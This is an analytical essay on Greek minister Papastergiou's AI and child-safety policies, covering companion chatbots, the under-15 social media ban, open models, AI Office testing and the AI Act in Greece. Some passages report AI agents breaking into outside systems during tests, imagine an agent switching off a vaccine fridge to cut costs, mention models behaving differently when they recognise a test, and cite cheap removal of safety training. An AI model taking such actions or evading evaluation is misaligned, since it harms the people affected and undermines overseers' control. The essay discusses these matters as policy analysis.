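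This makes his 2024 contrast between people and AI look less reassuring. An AI companion without feelings can still be dangerous in the way he described if it imitates them well enough that a lonely 13-year-old prefers it to other children, who are busy, moody and sometimes unkind. Filtering bad content won't prevent that, because every message may be polite and harmless.

The first remedy he named in Brussels, which fits the problem well, was to build protection into AI systems from the design stage and make providers clearly responsible for finding, assessing and limiting the risks. For an AI companion, that could mean ending long late-night sessions, or never telling a child that the companion will be sad if she leaves. Such measures would reduce the time children spend with these products, so providers will probably need legal pressure to adopt them. Papastergiou saw an opportunity in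 the EU Kids Act, a proposed law under negotiation, which he said could complement the AI Act.

### Age checks and the under-15 law

He also presented age verification and a European "digital age of majority", a common age below which children could not freely use certain services. Greece has gone ahead alone on social media. JURIST's *Greece prime minister announces plan to ban social media for children* reports that Mitsotakis announced a ban for under-15s in April 2026, and that Papastergiou said enforcement would probably involve fining platforms. Parliament approved the law in October after a debate of more than 16 hours. TechRadar's *Greece passes under-15 social media ban* reports that only the governing party voted in favour, while PASOK abstained and five other parties voted against. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

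Days before the vote, Antonis Mavropoulos complained in Dnews that the draft banned access without saying who had to prevent it, how, or what would happen if they failed. The law as passed requires providers to check ages, according to EconoTimes' *Greece Approves Bill to Restrict Social Media Access for Under-15s* (2026). The Express Tribune's *New Greece law bans social media for under-15s* (2026) reports harsh penalties for companies that don't comply. Index on Censorship's *Banning social media is a kneejerk reaction that should be resisted* makes the more basic objection that bans restrict expression even when governments have admirable reasons for them.

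Papastergiou's answer to the privacy problem is Kids Wallet, a state app. He explained in the October interview that it gives a platform no name or date of birth, only whether the user is above or below the age limit. The design is careful, and adults will benefit from something similar, because a platform can't keep out 14-year-olds without checking everyone else. Kids Wallet is reassuring because the platform never learns who the user is, but this conflicts with his plan for online identity, since traceability requires someone to keep that information. People may find it hard to trust Kids Wallet while the same minister campaigns for traceability.

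The EU proposal is milder than the Greek law. As Papastergiou described it, children from 13 to 15 could use some social media, but without personal accounts or endless scrolling, for at most an hour a day and not at night. He said this did not conflict with the Greek limit because today's platforms would not meet those conditions. He accepted, however, that Greece might have to amend parts of its law later.

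The interviewer asked Papastergiou how he would know whether the policy had worked. He listed passing the law, informing parents and helping children to see the real world. The first two are government actions, and he gave no measure for the third. He was franker about failure, saying that Australia's ban had not gone well and that people could get around the technical locks. He also said that "we have failed" if parents use their own phone or identity card to get a child past the check.

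Age limits for social media also don't cover the AI companions he warned about in December. The Greek law applies to platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. For AI, he is relying on the EU Kids Act, which he said in October was still many months away. Until then, a 14-year-old who can't use Instagram may well turn to a chatbot instead.

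## Ethical AI, concentrated power and who decides how much risk to accept

Papastergiou wants AI to serve people under rules that governments set, but he seldom explains what "responsible" or "ethical" AI would rule out. Most of the answer is in his remarks about extinction, the few companies that control the technology, and the AI Act.

### Fears of extinction

In his April 2024 session at Delphi, he said that Greece would find solutions through AI "without fears that the universe and human species will disappear", as Protothema reported. He was talking about health records, courts and certificates, and he was right about those uses, because an assistant that sends someone a marriage certificate poses no risk of human extinction.

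The remark is a weak reply to people who worry about extinction, because he gave no reason for thinking it unlikely and his mention of the universe makes the worry sound sillier than it is. A year earlier, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. They may be wrong, and they may like their products to sound powerful, but showing either would take an argument.

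He also left open what happens when an AI system does something its operators didn't want and can't quickly stop. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still want an answer to this more ordinary problem.

### Fukuyama's greater danger

Francis Fukuyama raised that problem when he and Papastergiou shared a panel at the 2025 Economist Government Roundtable. According to ANA-MPA, Fukuyama described two dangers. The first was the use of AI by "bad people for evil ends", which was already happening through deepfakes, hacking, scams and election rigging. The second, which he thought was worse, was agentic AI, which makes decisions and acts by itself in pursuit of a goal.

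These dangers need different remedies. If a fraudster clones a grandson's voice to get money from his grandmother, the police can look for the fraudster. But if a hospital tells an AI agent to cut its electricity bill, and the agent switches off the fridge that keeps the vaccines cold, nobody meant any harm, so the threat of prison would not have prevented it. The hospital needs to limit what the agent can switch off and have someone watching who can stop it.

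The agency reports no reply from Papastergiou, though a short news item may have left one out. His own examples, deepfakes and bots, were cases of misuse. He also said it was "up to us" to keep AI for tedious jobs, which assumes that people stay in charge of what they hand over, and Fukuyama worried that they might not.

The gov.gr assistant has one relevant safeguard. It is meant to ask for the user's consent before it produces a certificate, which works well for a single document. But an agent that takes forty steps to settle a dead parent's affairs would have to either ask at every step, until the user clicks "yes" without reading, or ask once and make the remaining decisions itself.

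Events since then have strengthened Fukuyama's case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by the evaluator METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during tests.

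### What AI should be for

Papastergiou's fullest description of AI that serves people came in December 2024 at the Athens Roundtable, an international meeting on AI and the rule of law, held that year at the OECD in Paris. In remarks published by Infocom, he called AI a "force for good" that would help to cure diseases such as cancer, warn people of extreme weather and give children everywhere equal chances in education. It would also act as a "digital twin" that takes on people's uncreative or tiring tasks. He ended by asking that AI governance prioritize the principles that protect "humanist and democratic ideals".

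This is about as close as he comes to defining human-centric AI, the EU's usual term for AI that serves people's interests and rights under human responsibility. But it is mostly a list of benefits, and an ethical standard also has to rule out some useful things. A cancer model would fit his description even if a company had built it from patients' records without asking them.

He did set a few limits in Paris. Besides his demands on providers about children, he said "we are not interested" in AI that runs on fossil fuels. That limit is strict, and awkward for Greece because gas-fired plants still produce a large share of its electricity.

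### "Very few" centres

In Paris he spoke mainly about power. He called the excessive concentration of information and algorithms in "very few, extremely few" centres the "elephant in the room". He wanted AI to have more owners and countries to develop local systems, because each country has something of its own to contribute, such as its music, traditions and language.

He argued that these centres respond more slowly the larger they are and become more disconnected the farther away they are. His point about size is doubtful, since the biggest AI companies release new models every few months, much faster than most ministries act. His point about distance is stronger, because a company in California has little reason to correct a model's mistakes about Greek inheritance law, and Greece has little leverage if the company raises its prices or withdraws the product.

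He also said that 90% of the data is in English and that the world's languages are therefore under threat. The figure fits some training sets, such as Llama 2's, which Meta reported in 2023 was just under 90% English. But English makes up only about half of the web, so part of the imbalance comes from choices developers can change. "Under threat" is also too strong for Greek, which has a state, schools and some 13 million speakers. The more likely harm is that Greeks get worse answers and pay more for them, because many models split Greek words into more pieces than English words and companies charge by the piece.

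His remedy was a large, open-source European language model, which anyone could download, run and change, with no "dependencies on third parties". That same month, a group of European universities and companies released EuroLLM-9B, which partly met this goal. They had trained the open model on a public supercomputer in Barcelona to cover all 24 official EU languages. It was far smaller than the leading commercial models, and closing that gap would be expensive.

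Greece finds it hard to avoid depending on foreign companies, even for its own AI models. The Institute for Language and Speech Processing in Athens made Meltemi (2024) by further training an open model from the French company Mistral on Greek text, and it built the successor, Krikri, from one of Meta's Llama models. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget and gives Greek users models better suited to them, but it only works as long as foreign companies keep publishing models.

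### Does spreading AI make it safer?

Papastergiou presented wider ownership and good governance as parts of one programme, but they can conflict. If a hospital in Thessaloniki runs an open model on its own computers, for example, its patients' data never leave the building, outside researchers can examine the model, and no foreign company can switch it off. If someone then discovers that the model gives dangerous advice about a common drug, its developer can publish a correction but can't make the hospital install it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can correct it for every customer overnight, though a faulty change would reach them all just as quickly, which is a good argument for having more than one supplier.

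Deliberate misuse is harder to deal with. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities. Once people have copies of an open model, nobody can recall them all. This matters a great deal if the model could help an amateur attack a power grid, but little if it explains building permits in Greek.

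The global coordination he called for at the end of the speech faces a similar problem, because governments can't bring five thousand developers to one table as they can the heads of five companies. But concentration has its own dangers, because five very rich companies can resist governments in ways that small ones can't.

The sensible compromise is to distribute modest models freely and be stricter with the most capable ones. The AI Act does something like this. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and open models above that threshold lose exemptions that apply to smaller ones. In Paris, Papastergiou set no such limit for his European model. His case is convincing for the local systems he described, but much less so for the most powerful models.

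### Who decides how much risk to accept

He raised the power of AI companies again on 1 December 2026, at the meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Brussels. "Governments cannot leave to technology companies the decision" about how much risk societies can bear, he said in a debate on AI safety, as Dounis reported. He added that Europe would make full use of AI only if citizens were convinced that "we can control it".

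He is right about the companies. A firm that releases a risky model collects the revenue, while most of the possible damage falls on people who never bought anything from it. In Europe, drug companies run the trials, but public authorities decide whether a drug's benefits justify its risks.

Governments have interests too, though. Papastergiou wants Greece to attract AI investment, and a government that wants a company's data centre may judge the company's model leniently. It would help if governments published the limits before anyone ran the tests, so that they couldn't change the limits afterwards.

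### Checking what companies promise

Papastergiou proposed using the computing power of Europe's AI Factories to support the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. Europe could then examine AI systems' safeguards and verify companies' assurances independently. Dounis paraphrases this part of the speech, so the exact wording is uncertain.

Suppose a company promises that its new model will not help anyone break into an electricity company's network. The AI Office would first have to make the promise precise, because a model may refuse a plain request but help a skilled person who keeps trying for a week.

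The testers would then need more access than a customer has. If they can only type questions, they may find failures but will struggle to show that there are no others. They would also want the records of the company's own tests and a version without the safety filters, to see what the model could do if the filters failed. Ideally they would get all this before the release.

The AI Office would also need expert testers, because weak ones miss what a dangerous model can do and make it look safe. It would need people who know how attackers get into electricity networks and people who know how to get the best work out of a model. They would also have to notice when a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. AI companies want to hire the same people, and pay better.

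The AI Office's full enforcement and investigation powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to a summary for members by FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also fine a company or require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

Finally, the testers need computing power. Asking a model one question takes almost none, but testing an agent means building an imitation electricity network and letting the agent attack it hundreds of times, with small changes, for hours at a stretch.

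Papastergiou's proposal supplies the computing power. It may also supply some of the expertise, because AI Factories employ people who know how to train and run models. Attacking a model is a different skill, however. The AI Act provides the access and legal powers, and his proposal adds nothing to them.

Even the computing power may help less than it seems. A company with a secret model will, reasonably, not want to copy it onto machines that researchers and start-ups share, since a stolen copy could do more harm than the flaw the testers were looking for. If the model stays on the company's servers, most of the computing happens there, though the AI Factories can still host the imitation network and analyse the results. The offer is most useful for open models, which testers can download. Papastergiou wants more of those, so the proposal fits his other plans.

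If Greece takes part, the AI Office's use of Daedalus will also leave less time on it for the researchers, start-ups and small firms that the ministry intends it to serve. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because an AI Factory might have to test a model that it had helped a local company build.

A good test only measures the risk. If the AI Office finds that the model helps a skilled attacker once in 200 attempts, someone still has to decide whether that is too often. Papastergiou says governments should decide, but he has proposed no limit and no procedure for agreeing on one.

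### No "one-sided burdens"

In Brussels, Papastergiou supported effective application of the AI Act and a coherent European framework, provided they did not impose one-sided burdens on European innovation.

This could mean that American and Chinese companies selling in Europe must obey the same rules as European ones. The AI Act already requires that, and such a requirement is compatible with strict testing. This could also mean that Europe should not impose costs that other regions don't. That is a much bigger concession, because it would let the least careful country set the standard for everyone.

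Publicly funded testing would ease part of the problem. A €2 million audit is trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up, so small European developers would gain most from publicly provided machines and testers. A promising European model that failed its test would be a harder case. If Papastergiou means what he said about companies and risk, the developer should have to fix the model before selling it, whatever its American rivals are doing.

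### The AI Act in Greece

Papastergiou has more control over how Greece applies the AI Act. He said in Enikos' *AI Act in Greece* (11 July 2026) that the debate about AI is "primarily about trust". Under the Act's risk-based rules, a chatbot that answers questions faces lighter duties than software that helps choose job applicants, assess pupils or decide who gets a public service. These rules give his talk of responsible AI some of the content that the Paris speech lacked, although the EU wrote them.

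On 4 June 2026, Papastergiou told the Quo Vadis AI Conference that Greece would be among the first four or five countries to bring the AI Act into national law, with a vote that month, Capital.gr reported. A parliamentary committee took up the bill on 9 July, where he called it "extremely necessary and useful", according to Dounis. Parliament passed it on 16 July, a minor delay of a few weeks. The Act required countries to name their authorities and set their penalties by 2 August 2025, so Greece was almost a year late, even if most of the others were later.

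The result, Law 5321/2026, makes the Hellenic Data Protection Authority responsible for policing banned uses of AI, many high-risk systems and the Act's transparency duties. This is a good choice because the authority is independent and has been willing to punish the state. In 2024 it fined the migration ministry €175,000 over two surveillance systems in centres for asylum seekers. The AI Office remains responsible for the general-purpose models he discussed in Brussels.

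In an interview that Dounis introduced the day before the vote, Vasilis Karkatzounis, the ministry's special secretary for AI, said the first phase would be for mapping and informing rather than "mass fines". He also said the state must be the first to follow the rules it sets for others. Early leniency is reasonable for a small firm that has never heard of the Act, but less so for a ministry that helped write the Greek law.

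Papastergiou presented the law mainly as good for business. "We choose innovation with rules," he said in a statement after the vote (quoted in Komninou, 2026, *AI Act*). He spoke of investment, competitiveness and a stable outlook for companies, and said that technology "acquires meaning" when it benefits society, for example through faster service and less bureaucracy. He didn't mention in the statement the job applicants or pupils whom the strictest rules are meant to protect.

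They will have to wait in any case. On 8 July, the day before the Greek committee first met, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties will not yet bind the maker of software that rejects a job applicant in Athens next spring.
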